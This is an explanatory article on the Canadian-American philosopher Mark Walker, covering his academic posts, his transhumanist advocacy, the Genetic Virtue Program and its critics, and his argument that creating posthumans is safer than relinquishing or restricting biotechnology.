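# Mark Walker: the career and arguments of a transhumanist philosopher

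## Who is Mark Walker, and what posts has Walker held?

Mark Alan Walker (born 1963) is a Canadian-American philosopher who teaches at New Mexico State University (NMSU) in Las Cruces and holds its Richard L. Hedden Endowed Chair. In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, Walker argues that philosophers are far too confident in their own theories. In ethics, Walker argues that people should use drugs, genetic engineering and other technology to become happier, longer-lived and more virtuous. Three books present much of this work: *Happy-People-Pills for All* (2013) on mood-improving drugs, *Free Money for All* (2016) on basic income, and *Outlines of Skeptical-Dogmatism* (2023) on philosophical scepticism.

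Walker's work on technology and happiness has received most of the attention from outside academic philosophy. HuffPost interviewed Walker about whether people should want to be happy at all. The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, ran a scathing post on a 2009 essay in which Walker argued that creating enhanced successors is the least dangerous way to avoid extinction. The post's author called this "doubling down" on humanity's earlier mistakes. *The tempting illusion of genetic virtue* is a reply to Walker's Genetic Virtue Program, a proposal to find genes that influence virtuous behaviour and promote them in future children.

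Transhumanism is the view that people can and ought to use technology to alter and improve human biology. Some transhumanists would find this "ought" too strong. In *Religion and Transhumanism*, Campbell and Walker (2005) define the view to include people who think only that humans "should be permitted to" remake their nature, for instance because everyone has a right to decide the make-up of their own body. Walker goes further and treats self-improvement as a duty. A posthuman is a being, descended from or made by humans, whose capacities so far exceed ours that it counts as a new kind.

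Enhancement means using technology to raise a healthy person's capacities rather than to treat illness. Prescribing a mood-lifter to someone with no sign of depression is enhancement, whereas prescribing an antidepressant to a depressed patient is treatment. Consequentialism is the view that acts and policies are right or wrong according to how good their results are, so a consequentialist would judge such a drug by its effects on people's lives and give no independent weight to whether it is natural. IAI's author page, *Mark Alan Walker*, classes Walker as a consequentialist. An existential risk is one that would end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects, such as a plague that killed everyone or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered.

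### From Canberra to Las Cruces

Walker received a doctorate from the Australian National University in 1994, according to New Mexico State University's departmental staff profile, *Mark Walker*, which doesn't give a thesis title. Walker's interest in scepticism dates back at least to the early 2000s, well before the books on pills and basic income. A paper from that time gives a fair idea of the kind of philosopher Walker was before turning to technology.

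Walker (2002), in *On The Fourfold Root Of Philosophical Skepticism*, starts from the traditional definition of knowledge, under which a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and they have good justification for it. Edmund Gettier showed that these conditions are not enough, and Walker illustrates this with a case adapted from Bertrand Russell. Fred has worked in an office for forty years, and the clock there has always kept time. One morning Fred sees that the clock reads nine and believes it is nine. It is nine, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Fred's belief is true and justified, yet most people would deny that Fred knows the time.

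Philosophers have spent decades looking for a theory of the missing condition. Walker names it instead, calling a belief "gettier" when it is free of this sort of luck, and adds this as a fourth condition for knowledge. Walker concedes that this labels the problem without solving it. A sceptic can then attack any of the four conditions. The sceptic can challenge justification in the familiar way, by asking how anyone could rule out being a brain in a vat, suggest that our true beliefs are true by luck, or question the truth condition itself. The sceptic can also doubt whether human minds can form the right beliefs, because the correct account of the world may need concepts that we are not equipped to have. That limit could be biological, and by 2005 Walker was writing about using technology to raise it.

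In these years Walker lived in Canada and taught at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, in the philosophy department and the Arts & Science Programme. Walker also had a post at Trinity College, part of the University of Toronto. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to enhancement, described Walker as a research associate in philosophy at Trinity in *Mark Walker on superlongevity*, its report of a talk in April 2006. The title does not necessarily mean that Walker was paid or taught there.

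The talk was about radically longer lives, and about twenty people came. Walker spent an hour on the worries that very long lives would become boring and that the planet would become overcrowded. Walker's answers to the second included a voluntary "non-proliferation pact" under which people would choose not to have children. In 2007 Walker published a reply in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* to the ethicist Peter Singer, who had argued that there are good utilitarian reasons to reject technology that doubles the human lifespan. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Walker drew on studies in which people tend to be happiest late in life, and saw no reason why much longer lives should break the pattern. This is quite an extrapolation, since the studies could not include anyone who had lived that long.

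The year Walker moved to New Mexico is less certain. The introduction that Campbell and Walker wrote for a journal issue dated April 2005 gives an NMSU address for Walker, a year before an IEET biography placed Walker in Toronto. The two documents may not conflict, since editors can change an address on a web page later, and a research associate can also hold a job elsewhere. If they do conflict, the 2006 biography is the better guide because it accompanied an event in Toronto that spring, and it would put the move in 2006 or later.

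Walker rose from assistant to associate to full professor at NMSU. An undated author's note, *Mark Alan Walker*, lists Walker as an assistant professor. Hoepli's *Free Money for All*, an Italian bookseller's listing for Walker's book of that name, reprints an author's note that lists Walker as an associate professor. The promotion to full professor therefore probably came after that book. Walker was still a full professor in July 2026, according to the department's list, New Mexico State University's *Faculty*.

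### The Hedden Chair and the work at NMSU

Walker holds the Richard L. Hedden Endowed Chair in Advanced Philosophical Studies at New Mexico State University. An endowed chair is a post with its own permanent fund. The university invests a donor's gift and uses the income to support the holder's salary and research. New Mexico State says on its agricultural college's pages that such chairs help it attract and keep good staff, and permanently link the name of a person or company to the university. Hedden was presumably the donor, or someone the donor wished to honour, but the philosophy department's profile of Walker doesn't name the donor or give the date of the gift.

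Universities tend to reserve endowed chairs for established full professors, but the log-cabin note already lists Walker as both holder of the Hedden Chair and an assistant professor. The chair is a distinction, but for a good part of Walker's time in the post it did not indicate long seniority.

Jean-Paul Vessel, a colleague of Walker's at New Mexico State University, describes their department as a "small, undergraduate-only philosophy program" in the university's *NMSU philosophy professor to retire after nearly 40 years* (2026). Such a programme has no doctoral students to carry a professor's ideas to other universities, so Walker's influence has had to spread mainly through print, talks and organisations.

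Walker has put a good deal of effort into teaching undergraduates, though. In Walker's best-known course, "Should We Want To Be Happy?", about thirty third- and fourth-year students study philosophy, psychology, economics and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a society whose drugged citizens are content and achieve very little. Walker told HuffPost that for one class, most of the students put on togas, stand outside the student union and play Socrates, offering passers-by chocolate in exchange for wisdom about happiness. Passers-by tend to give answers like beer and video games, and the students learn to recognize that these answers confuse what causes happiness with what happiness is.

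Walker also reported that perhaps 70 per cent of students think people in our world live better lives than the happy citizens of Huxley's, while the rest think the opposite. This is weak evidence about what people in general value, because it is an estimate from classes taught by someone with a stake in the question. It does show that Walker wants students to debate whether a good life consists only of feeling good.

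Walker has also published on teaching methods. A 2017 article in *Teaching Philosophy* describes "Socratic Note Taking", in which students write down questions about a reading and answer them as they go. In a trial of the technique, half the students in two sections of a philosophy course used it in alternating weeks. All the students took weekly quizzes, and the instructors varied the stakes.

The rest of the publication record is more varied than Walker's reputation as a transhumanist would lead one to expect. PhilPeople gives Walker's specialities as epistemology, applied ethics, and social and political philosophy. The list includes papers on scepticism in the *Journal of Philosophy* (2016) and *Philosophical Studies* (2020), which are among the discipline's most selective journals, as well as a 2008 argument that Canada's hate-speech laws suppress one political viewpoint and so infringe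 on free and fair elections. A 2025 chapter on geoengineering asks what temperature and carbon dioxide level people ought to choose for the planet once they can set them. (The same list contains a 2018 meta-analysis of prosocial media from *Developmental Psychology*. That paper is not Walker's.)

### Organisations

Walker sat on the board of the World Transhumanist Association from 2002 to 2006. The association, which later renamed itself Humanity+, was the movement's main international body, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom was its president in 2003. Walker's most visible contribution from that period was trying to get transhumanists and religious believers to talk to each other.

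It began in 2003, when a group from a summer seminar on Christianity and science at Oxford invited Bostrom to an informal discussion. Heidi Campbell, a communication scholar, and Walker then started exchanging papers, and their correspondence led to plans for a journal issue and a conference. A workshop followed at Green College, Oxford, in July 2004. "Transhumanism, Faith and Hope" took place that August at Trinity College, Toronto, just before the association's annual meeting.

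Campbell and Walker thought most of the day was good, but in the open discussion near the end, several transhumanists turned to how to manipulate believers out of their ignorance to increase the movement's numbers. Campbell and Walker write that some of those present found the suggestion that believers are weak-minded "painfully embarrassing", and that transhumanists often voice the same view when religion comes up on their mailing lists. Walker's own contribution to the issue defends the claim that a person can consistently be both religious and a transhumanist. This position is fairly unpopular on both sides, and Walker took it while serving on the board of an organisation some of whose members regarded believers as weak-minded.

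The issue appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed online journal that the IEET publishes. Walker guest-edited the issue with Campbell and has served on the journal's editorial board since at least 2006. Walker has also written for it regularly, including papers on the future of philosophy (2002), cognitive enhancement (2008) and copying minds onto computers (2011). The journal has since become the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, according to *Russel Blackford*, Babeș-Bolyai University's biography of the journal's former editor-in-chief. In 2021, Walker co-wrote a paper for the renamed journal on why the universe may become less predictable as intelligent beings gain control over more of it.

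Some accounts describe Walker as a fellow of the IEET and others as a director. The institute's own pages support director. Its 2006 report of the Toronto talk mentions no IEET post, but by September 2013 Walker was on the board, according to a notice about the happiness book (IEET, 2013). In August 2026, IEET's *Board of Directors* still listed Walker as one of five directors. Walker is not on the separate list of fellows that IEET displayed in May 2026, but that list covers only current fellows, so Walker may have been one earlier. The board page still describes Walker as an associate professor, a rank Walker no longer holds. The entry has evidently not been updated for some time, so it is weaker evidence of an active role than its date suggests.

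Walker also founded and was president of Permanent End International, a non-profit organisation that aimed to end hunger, illiteracy and environmental degradation. It promoted modular aquaponics systems as a way for poor communities to produce food. Aquaponics combines fish farming with growing plants. The fish waste feeds the plants, and the plants clean the water for the fish.

The charity closed in 2007, but sources disagree on whether it started in 2003 or 2004. The evidence for 2004 is somewhat better. Brain Preservation Foundation's *Mark Walker* gives that year, and its wording matches the IEET's biography so closely that it probably derives from text Walker supplied. Perhaps Walker began the work in one year and registered the organisation in the next. Either way, Walker was promoting fish tanks as a way to reduce hunger during the same period as serving on the World Transhumanist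 Association's board and advocating the redesign of human nature.

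## Why did Walker come to think human nature should be improved by technology?

Walker came to the idea of improving human beings by asking whether they are clever enough to do philosophy, a question that dates back to the doctoral thesis Walker finished in Canberra. Walker (1994) argued in *Becoming Gods* that humans must try to create a new species of philosophers if they are to complete philosophy, by which Walker meant reaching the whole truth about the universe and our place in it. Natural selection made our brains, but it doesn't guarantee a creature that can understand everything. Walker suggested engineering beings as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees, as an experiment to see whether they do better. The conclusion was only conditional, because Walker left aside whether anyone ought to complete philosophy.

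### Better philosophers

Walker developed the argument in *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy*, a paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He signed the March 2002 announcement of the new volume as editor-in-chief, so the paper appeared in a journal he ran, although he thanks two anonymous referees in the paper.

Philosophers have traditionally wanted a final theory of everything, which seems a lot to expect from a recently evolved ape. Some philosophers deny that this goal exceeds human abilities. Pragmatists such as Richard Rorty reduce philosophy's ambitions to fit those abilities. Thomas Nagel keeps the ambitions and thinks we should pursue them, knowing that we will mostly fail. Walker, who had called himself "a recovering pragmatist" in a mailing-list exchange the year before, proposes to make better philosophers. He calls this "inflationism" because it would increase philosophers'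 abilities instead of reducing philosophy's ambitions.

Walker worries about limits on what humans can think, rather than on what they can prove. A cosmologist choosing between the big bang and a steady-state universe may fear that the evidence is misleading. But if the true theory needed 10^54 separate initial conditions, no human could formulate it, let alone test it. Walker quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who pointed out that we happily accept such limits for every other species, and that nobody would be impressed by a proof that spiders can grasp the true science.

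Donald Davidson had argued that this kind of superior understanding makes no sense. If another mind conceived of the world in a way closed to us, we could not translate its language into ours, and Davidson thought that all languages are translatable into one another. Walker replies that Davidson considers only cases where translation works fully in both directions or fails in both, but it might also fail in just one. An adult can put everything a five-year-old says into adult speech, but the child can't do the reverse. Our language might be related to a superior being's in the same way.

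Walker adds that even if Davidson is right about languages, superior beings might use something else. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. These calls carry information but don't amount to a language. A "hyperlanguage" might be to our languages what ours are to those calls. Walker doesn't claim to have refuted Davidson, and his reply doesn't settle whether any truths are beyond our reach, but it does make them hard to rule out by reasoning alone.

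Walker used biology to argue that such minds are possible. Across species, a larger brain relative to body size tends to go with greater intelligence. A great ape with a body the size of ours would have a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres, whereas ours is about 1,300. Walker asked what a primate with 2,200 could do, and called this creature "Homo bigheadus". He noted that biologists had already enlarged the brains of frog embryos by inserting genetic material. He thought people would probably know how to do the same to a human embryo within 5 to 25 years. Other possible routes were selective breeding and computers, which the roboticist Hans Moravec expected to match human intelligence by about 2040.

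The brain-size argument is weak because the correlation holds between species that evolved over millions of years, which makes it poor evidence of what enlarging a human embryo's brain would do. Walker concedes much of this. He accepts that dolphins would count as cleverer than us if the correlation had no exceptions, that the brain's organisation may matter more than its size, and that a bigger head might need a stronger heart and skeleton. But inflationism requires only one of the routes to work.

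Walker again left open whether we ought to create such beings, and mentioned that they might turn on us. But by then he had probably gone further in private argument. A mailing-list post of June 2001 is signed "Mark" and is almost certainly Walker's, because it belongs to the same discussion as the remark about pragmatism. The writer defines transhumanism as the thesis that we ought to use technology to try to perfect our natures, and adds that Plato would share the goal but pursue it through philosophical education. Walker next set out to argue that education isn't enough.

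### The Genetic Virtue Program

Walker (2003) begins *Genetic Virtue* with a news story about a fight between some ninety teenagers with bats and knives in a wealthy part of Canada. One died and three were left in critical condition. Nobody could blame war or systemic poverty. Walker asks whether upbringing can ever eradicate this sort of evil if it fails even there. He uses "evil" in an ordinary, non-religious sense that covers war, the battering of women and the torture of animals for pleasure.

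Evil exists in every known society, and Walker infers that some of it comes from our biology. On this view, education and social pressure can reduce evil but can't eliminate it unless our nature changes. The premise about biology is fairly modest, since even someone who attributed 10 per cent of our moral failings to biology and 90 per cent to upbringing could accept it.

I̶t̶ is still open to doubt.

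A failing found in every known society may not be biological, because every known society also has scarcity, strangers and parents who make mistakes. Walker accepts that whether such failings are biological is an empirical question, and he hopes the programme would help to answer it.

The work would start with ethicists, who would describe each virtue as a lasting pattern of behaviour, because personality psychologists study such patterns and geneticists can look for their causes. Walker picks truthfulness, justice and caring. Aristotle describes truthful people as neither boasting about their qualities nor playing them down, but ethicists would have to say more, such as whether a truthful person should tell an aunt that her polka-dot dress is ugly, or tell Nazis at the door that fugitives are in the house. Walker's example of injustice is a roommate who eats three of the four slices of a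 shared pie. Caring has to cover distant strangers as well as family.

Psychologists would then measure how far people have these virtues, though dishonest people may answer questionnaires about honesty falsely. They might also find that what seems to be one virtue is really two. For example, caring for one's family and caring about humanity could have quite different psychological sources, and perhaps only one of them is heritable. Researchers would estimate heritability from twin, family and adoption studies, and geneticists would look for the genes involved. Prospective parents could then choose embryos with promising genes, or have a laboratory alter an embryo's genes. Upbringing would still matter, because Walker expects the genes only to make virtue easier to learn.

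All this assumes that people have stable characters. Some social psychologists think circumstances explain behaviour much better, and they cite Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which 26 of 40 people obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. Walker answers that the result could equally reveal a very stable trait, obedience to authority. This is a fair reply, but it creates a problem for the programme. Breeders can select only for differences, so if everyone shares a moral defect, such as a proneness to the kinds of evil found in every society, there are no better embryos to choose. Selection could at most reproduce the best people we already have, and anything beyond that would require new genes.

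Walker calls the evidence that virtues are heritable "somewhat circumstantial". Genetic differences account for roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the variation between people in many personality traits, including agreeableness, which overlaps with caring because it includes being helpful and compassionate. The evidence for truthfulness and justice is thinner. For truthfulness, Walker relies on apes that give false food calls and on the heritability of antisocial personality disorder, of which lying is one symptom. For justice, the evidence includes experiments by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. Their subjects solved a logical puzzle about 25 per cent of the time in its usual form and about 75 per cent when it concerned a social contract. That may show that humans evolved to detect cheats, which is different from being fair.

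### Would the children really be virtuous?

To get the programme started, Walker assumes that behaving virtuously is enough to be virtuous. Aristotle would reject this, because he held that virtuous people must also know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake and take pleasure in it. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because he fears the police behaves honestly but lacks the virtue of honesty.

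Some consequentialists accept Walker's assumption, since they care about a disposition's effects. But Walker argues that the programme does not need it. Suppose 60 of 100 subjects behave truthfully. Researchers could then exclude five who take no pleasure in telling the truth, five who lack the right knowledge, and five who tell the truth compulsively. The remaining 45 would be virtuous by Aristotle's standard, and geneticists could study them instead. The logic is fine, but the sorting would be extremely difficult. Researchers would have to identify people's motives reliably, in samples large enough for genetics, and a person who wants to seem virtuous has good reason to mislead them.

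Another worry is that genetically selected children would not choose virtue freely. Walker imagines Abdul, who is virtuous in Aristotle's sense, and a clone of Abdul. He argues that if Abdul's genes did not stop Abdul from being virtuous, the same genes can't stop the clone from being virtuous. This seems right as far as genes go, but critics may care more that somebody picked the clone's genes to produce a certain character, which nobody did for Abdul.

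Walker answers that worry by arguing that parents already try to shape their children's characters. His "companions in innocence" argument is that every objection to the genetic method applies equally to moral education, and since nobody gives up moral education, the objections can't be decisive. One possible objection is that virtue would deserve less praise if it came easily. Walker compares identical twins, Jill, who grows up in a vicious society, and Lil, who grows up in a virtuous one. If both turn out equally good, Jill deserves more credit, but it would be absurd to conclude that we should stop teaching children to be good.

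I find the parallel most convincing for embryo selection.

The parallel is weaker for gene editing, because a mistake could harm a child in ways that no upbringing would, and the child's descendants could inherit the mistake.

### The 2010 forum

Walker published the full proposal in *Politics and the Life Sciences* in 2009, with a stronger claim than in the draft. The draft concludes that the programme is worth exploring, whereas the published abstract refers to a "moral necessity". The journal ran a forum on the article in 2010, and most contributors disliked the article.

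Athena Andreadis, a cell biologist at the University of Massachusetts Medical School, complains in *The tempting illusion of genetic virtue* that Walker lists caveats while implying that they hardly matter. A popular version of the critique, *Miranda Wrongs* (2010), explains the biology. Genes encode proteins and RNAs, and Andreadis denies that there are genes for virtue or any other complex behaviour. Genes work in networks that respond constantly to the environment. The first cloned cat did not look or act like the original, which casts doubt on the expectation that Abdul's clone would resemble Abdul. Six genome regions that researchers had linked most strongly to IQ accounted for about 1 per cent of the differences in it.

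Much of this criticism is aimed at the idea that changing a single gene could make someone virtuous, which Walker never held. In the draft, he says plainly that many genes would be involved and would only influence behaviour. Andreadis makes a better point, that because one gene usually does several jobs, altering it to improve character could damage something else. This is a strong objection to editing genes, but a weaker one to choosing among embryos that the parents produced in the ordinary way.

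Larry Arnhart, who writes about Darwinism and politics, also doubts the science. In *Can Virtue be Genetically Engineered?* (2010), he found only one real candidate gene in the 2009 article, a dopamine receptor gene linked to novelty seeking. Walker cited two studies from 1996 but not a 2002 review of later research that found the connection was small. Arnhart also asks who would set the standards of virtue. Walker leaves the choice to parents because governments might become tyrannical. But parents could disagree about whether, say, a soldier's courage is a virtue or part of the evil the programme is supposed to eliminate, which makes it hard to leave the choice to them.

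Jamie Bronstein, a historian at Walker's own university, grants in *Objecting to the Genetic Virtue Program* that Walker has perhaps identified the central ethical malady of our civilisation. But Bronstein thinks history gives more hope for moral progress through socialisation than Walker allows. Walker replies in *In defense of the Genetic Virtue Program* that the article never denies that socialisation could improve us further, and that Walker has recommended improving it. This is accurate, and the 2003 draft is equally clear on the point, but it also calls the programme "the only hope on the horizon" for escaping humanity's history of slaughter. If better schools and institutions could remove most of the evil, even if never all of it, a costly and uncertain genetic programme would be much less urgent.

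The philosopher Nicholas Agar also contributed to the forum. Walker's clearest ally in it was Russell Blackford, who has also edited the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* and so belonged to Walker's own circle. In *Genetically engineered people*, Blackford agrees that genetic and environmental ways of encouraging virtue do not differ morally, and he rejects the objection that the genetic way would take away children's freedom or autonomy.

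Philosophers have continued to disagree about moral enhancement. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014) reviewed 85 articles on the subject, including Walker's, in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*. In *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, Kudlek (2022) found that the debate was still extremely polarised, with no consensus on any relevant aspect.

### Heritable is not the same as predictable

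The scientific dispute depends on the difference between knowing how heritable a trait is and predicting it from an embryo's DNA, which Walker recognises but treats rather optimistically. Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait among people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. Researchers can estimate it by comparing identical and fraternal twins, without reading any DNA. So they can find that a trait is 40 per cent heritable without anyone knowing which of five embryos will have most of it. To predict that, parents would need to know which genetic variants affect the trait and by how much.

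Walker took early discoveries about novelty seeking as a sign that geneticists would find these variants. Those discoveries came from candidate-gene studies, in which researchers pick a gene in advance and test whether it is associated with a trait. According to *The Golden Age of Behavior Genetics* (2022), such studies have mostly fallen out of favour among behaviour geneticists. Researchers now scan the whole genome in very large samples and combine many tiny effects into a polygenic score, which estimates a person's genetic tendency towards a trait.

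By a rough calculation, the gain from choosing embryos depends heavily on how well the genetic score predicts the trait. This assumes that caring is 40 per cent heritable, that the genetic effects simply add up, and that parents choose the best of five embryos. Siblings have about half the genetic variation of the wider population. If the parents had perfect knowledge of the genes, the chosen child would on average be about half a standard deviation more caring than a child chosen at random, which would move a child from the middle of the population to about the 70th percentile. With a score that captured 5 per cent of the differences between people, the gain would be less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the child would reach about the 57th percentile. Choosing for truthfulness and justice as well would reduce the gain in each trait. The programme could therefore achieve very little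 even if Walker is right about heritability.

### Longer lives and the same person

Walker's 2007 reply to Peter Singer defends a different change to human nature, a much longer lifespan. If the planet has room for only so many people, someone who lives for 160 years takes the place of two people who would live for 80 each. A utilitarian should prefer the two shorter lives if people's later years are less happy than their early ones. Walker argues that the later years are happier, which would favor the longer life, so the studies of happiness in old age matter to his reply. But people may be content in old age partly because they know that time is short and spend it on what matters to them. In that case, a longer life might only postpone the contentment.

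Living much longer or becoming more intelligent raises the question of whether someone would still be the same person afterwards. If becoming vastly more intelligent would replace me with someone else, I have no selfish reason to want it. Walker discussed this problem in the 2008 paper on cognitive enhancement, in the 2011 paper on uploading (copying minds onto computers), and again in 2020.

The paper on uploading relies on a distinction between token and type identity. Two copies of *Brave New World* are two tokens (particular objects) of one type (the novel). If someone burns one copy, that token is gone but the novel survives. Walker grants that uploading does not preserve the token, so in one sense the original person does not survive. But it does preserve the type, and Walker thinks a person could reasonably find this worth losing the token for. A difficulty is that a type can have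 many tokens at once. If a computer copy of someone were already running, few people would expect the original to face death calmly because of it.

Embryo selection also raises the question of identity. Parents who edit an embryo may improve the child it becomes, but choosing one embryo over another does not make any child more virtuous, because it brings a different child into existence.

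## Why does Walker hold that creating posthumans is the safest course?

When Walker proposed making better philosophers, he left open whether anyone ought to create posthumans. In his 2009 essay "Ship of Fools", he argued that we ought to, because it is the safest thing to do. Creating posthumans would be dangerous, but he thinks we are already developing technology that will probably destroy us if we stay as we are.

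Walker's essay came out of a dispute between transhumanists and their critics. In June 2008, *The Global Spiral*, an online journal of the Metanexus Institute, published a special issue on transhumanism in which every contributor was critical. According to Metanexus' *Humans Plus or Minus*, the introduction to a later book, some transhumanists thought the critics had misrepresented them. The journal gave them their own issue in February 2009, which included Walker's essay. The book, *H+/-: Transhumanism and Its Critics* (2011), reprinted it with essays from both sides.

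*Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?* (2009), a post by the American religious magazine First Things, reproduces the essay's opening. In it, Walker sets aside the argument that anyone who values intelligence, happiness and virtue should want beings with more of them, and takes up the objection that creating posthumans is a needless risk. He grants that it may be "a very dangerous social experiment" but replies that "it is even more dangerous not to attempt it", because a human-only future will very probably end in extinction. So he has to show only that the other policies are worse, not that posthumans would be safe.

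### Giving the technology up

Walker worries that biotechnology is spreading to small groups. Building a nuclear arsenal takes a state, whereas hobbyists were already experimenting with DNA when he wrote. Biotechnology is also dual-use, meaning that knowledge and tools developed for peaceful purposes can also be used for destructive ones.

The risk of a global catastrophe grows as more people gain the power to cause one. Suppose, for illustration, that anyone with this power has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, by accident or on purpose. If ten governments have the power, the yearly risk is one in 100,000. If 100,000 people have it, the yearly risk is almost 10 per cent, even though nobody has become more careless or wicked.

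How close we are to that situation is a separate question. A commenter on The New Atlantis blog complained that they saw no evidence Walker had consulted experts about how serious the danger was. The complaint is reasonable because Walker's argument depends on a very extreme catastrophe. An engineered disease could kill a large part of humanity without ending it, and the survivors might rebuild. Walker does not always distinguish the end of civilisation from the end of the species.

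Relinquishment means giving up a whole field of technology because it is too dangerous. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, quotes Walker's case against it at length. To be completely safe from genetic engineering, we would have to destroy the existing tools and knowledge as well as stop new research, and Walker finds it hard to imagine how we could. Prohibition failed in the United States partly because so many people knew how to brew and had the equipment, and he thinks the same conditions have made biohacking possible. A ban would also have to be global. Countries with advanced biotechnology won't give it up without good assurances that all the others are doing the same.

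The comparison with Prohibition isn't very close, because millions of Americans wanted to drink but hardly anyone wants to cause a plague. Even a ban that missed some secret laboratories could do a lot of good. In the example above, reducing the number of people with the power from 100,000 to 1,000 would cut the yearly risk from almost 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Verdoux objects that bans drive research underground, where amateurs are more dangerous than professionals in a controlled laboratory. But even if each of the remaining thousand became ten times as dangerous, the yearly risk would be only about 1 per cent. Walker asks how relinquishment could make us "completely immune", which is a much higher standard than he sets for his own policy.

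Walker's argument about states is stronger. They agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, but the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty, kept developing them in secret. Relinquishment would also deprive us of the medical benefits of genetic engineering, including defences against natural diseases.

### Steady-as-she-goes

Walker calls using technology to change human beings "person-engineering" and using it to change their surroundings "world-engineering." The steady-as-she-goes policy is to continue world-engineering but refuse person-engineering. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama takes roughly this position, because he thinks that equal rights depend on an essence all humans share and that enhancement could destroy it. Walker objects that Fukuyama does not address dual use. If we keep developing the new biology for medicine and industry, Walker argues, the dangerous uses will come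 with it, and the people who have to manage them will be no wiser than we are.

This is a good reply to Fukuyama, but a government could refuse person-engineering and still address dual use by controlling equipment, watching for outbreaks and stockpiling vaccines. In *Human Extinction and Farsighted Universal Surveillance*, Walker (2012) later considered a much more drastic response to the same growing threat, placing microscopic sensors everywhere. He suggested developing technology to mask the many details of people's private lives that are irrelevant to security, and conjectured that the public would then be more willing to accept the sensors.

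Universal surveillance would not require anyone to become posthuman. It might even make relinquishment easier, since countries could use the sensors to check whether their rivals had disarmed. The sensors might prove impossible to build, or governments might abuse them. But if universal surveillance is a serious option, then relinquishment, carrying on regardless and creating posthumans are not the only choices.

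### What posthumans would add

Walker argues that posthumans, though they could be dangerous, "probably won't have much more capacity for evil" than we have or soon will have. Once a small group can end civilisation, it can't do much worse, and he says we have "almost hit the wall". He also argues that our fears about the new technology are fears of stupidity, which causes accidents, and viciousness, which leads to attacks. He therefore thinks the best candidates to lead us through the danger would be the brightest and most virtuous, by which he means posthumans, perhaps with the help of the Genetic Virtue Program.

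The point about the wall is weaker than it looks, because having the power to end civilisation is different from being likely to succeed at it. A posthuman might succeed where a hobbyist would probably fail. Even if Walker is right that posthumans would add little to the danger, that gives us no reason to create them. If they were no better than us, we would be taking on the risk of the experiment for nothing. His case depends on posthumans being wiser and more virtuous than us, and using those qualities to protect everyone.

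It is unclear how posthumans would do that. The commenter on The New Atlantis blog asked why the most intelligent, wise and good people don't already run the world, and why engineering them would make them more likely to. Creating a few hundred posthumans would not in itself change what the hobbyists could do. The posthumans might invent better defences or persuade people to let them govern. Alternatively, people could become posthuman themselves, but this would work only if nearly everyone did. If 90 per cent of the 100,000 people in the earlier example became perfectly safe, the other 10,000 would still create a yearly risk of about 1 per cent.

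Verdoux makes the best case that greater intelligence would be useful. Human knowledge has grown so quickly that each person understands a shrinking share of it, and minds that could take in more might notice dangers that we miss. This could plausibly prevent accidents, but it is less obvious that it would prevent attacks.

### A worked example

Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on the size of the risks. If a human-only world had a 0.5 per cent risk of extinction every year (an illustrative figure, not Walker's), its chance of surviving a century would be 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent, leaving about a 39 per cent chance of extinction.

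Now suppose that posthumans arrive after 40 years and cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent. If creating them were perfectly safe, our chance of surviving the century would be 0.995^40 × 0.999^60, or about 77 per cent. Let r be the risk that the project itself causes extinction. Creating posthumans improves our chances only if

(1 − r) × 0.77 > 0.61

which means that r must be less than about 21 per cent. If posthumans arrive after 80 years instead, r must be less than about 8 per cent. We face the first 80 years without them whatever we decide, and they then have only 20 years in which to make up for the risk of creating them.

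In *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* (2008), Walker wrote that the technology to attempt to create posthumans was "much closer than many realize", and named genetics, nanotechnology and computer implants as possible means this century. But an attempt may fail, and the dates in the example are for successful attempts.

How much posthumans reduce the risk matters as much as when they arrive. If they arrived after 40 years but reduced the yearly risk only to 0.4 per cent, the project would be worthwhile only if r were below about 6 per cent.

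Published guesses about the risk of extinction differ enough to change how much risk we should accept in creating posthumans. Verdoux cites the philosopher John Leslie, who puts the risk of extinction at 30 per cent over the next 500 years, and Nick Bostrom, who thinks we should put it at no less than 25 per cent over the next 100. The astronomer Martin Rees gives us about an even chance of getting through this century. Spread evenly, these come to yearly risks of about 0.07, 0.29 and 0.7 per cent. If posthumans arrived after 40 years and cut the risk by four-fifths, as in the example, the highest risk we should accept in creating them would be about 3 per cent on Leslie's estimate, 13 per cent on Bostrom's and 28 per cent on Rees's. Bostrom warns that people who think extinction is likely may be more inclined to write books about it. The estimates also cover every kind of disaster, including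 some that a project to create posthumans could make more likely.

Walker's case seems much stronger over a longer period. Over 500 years instead of 100, with posthumans again arriving after 40, creating them would be worth a risk of up to about 84 per cent, because the benefit of a lower yearly risk accumulates. But by the same arithmetic, delaying posthumans by ten years would reduce our chance of survival by only about 4 per cent of its value. If another ten years of research could make the project four percentage points safer, it would be better to wait. An argument that creating posthumans is better than never creating them therefore doesn't establish that we should do it as soon as we can.

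### Whose survival, and whose virtue?

The post on Futurisms, a blog of The New Atlantis, raises objections that better estimates would not settle. The political scientist Charles T. Rubin may have written it, since *Introducing Futurisms* names him as one of the blog's lead authors. It probably dates from the summer of 2010, because a comment under it links to an August 2010 article and describes that article as just published.

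The critic says that Walker's argument might seem to be a tautology, that if we succeed in making smarter and more virtuous beings, they will do smarter and more virtuous things. Walker can correctly reply that he is proposing a bet and admits that it could go wrong. But anyone deciding whether to take the bet needs some idea of how likely posthumans are to turn out well, not just a "high probability" that humans will go extinct on their own.

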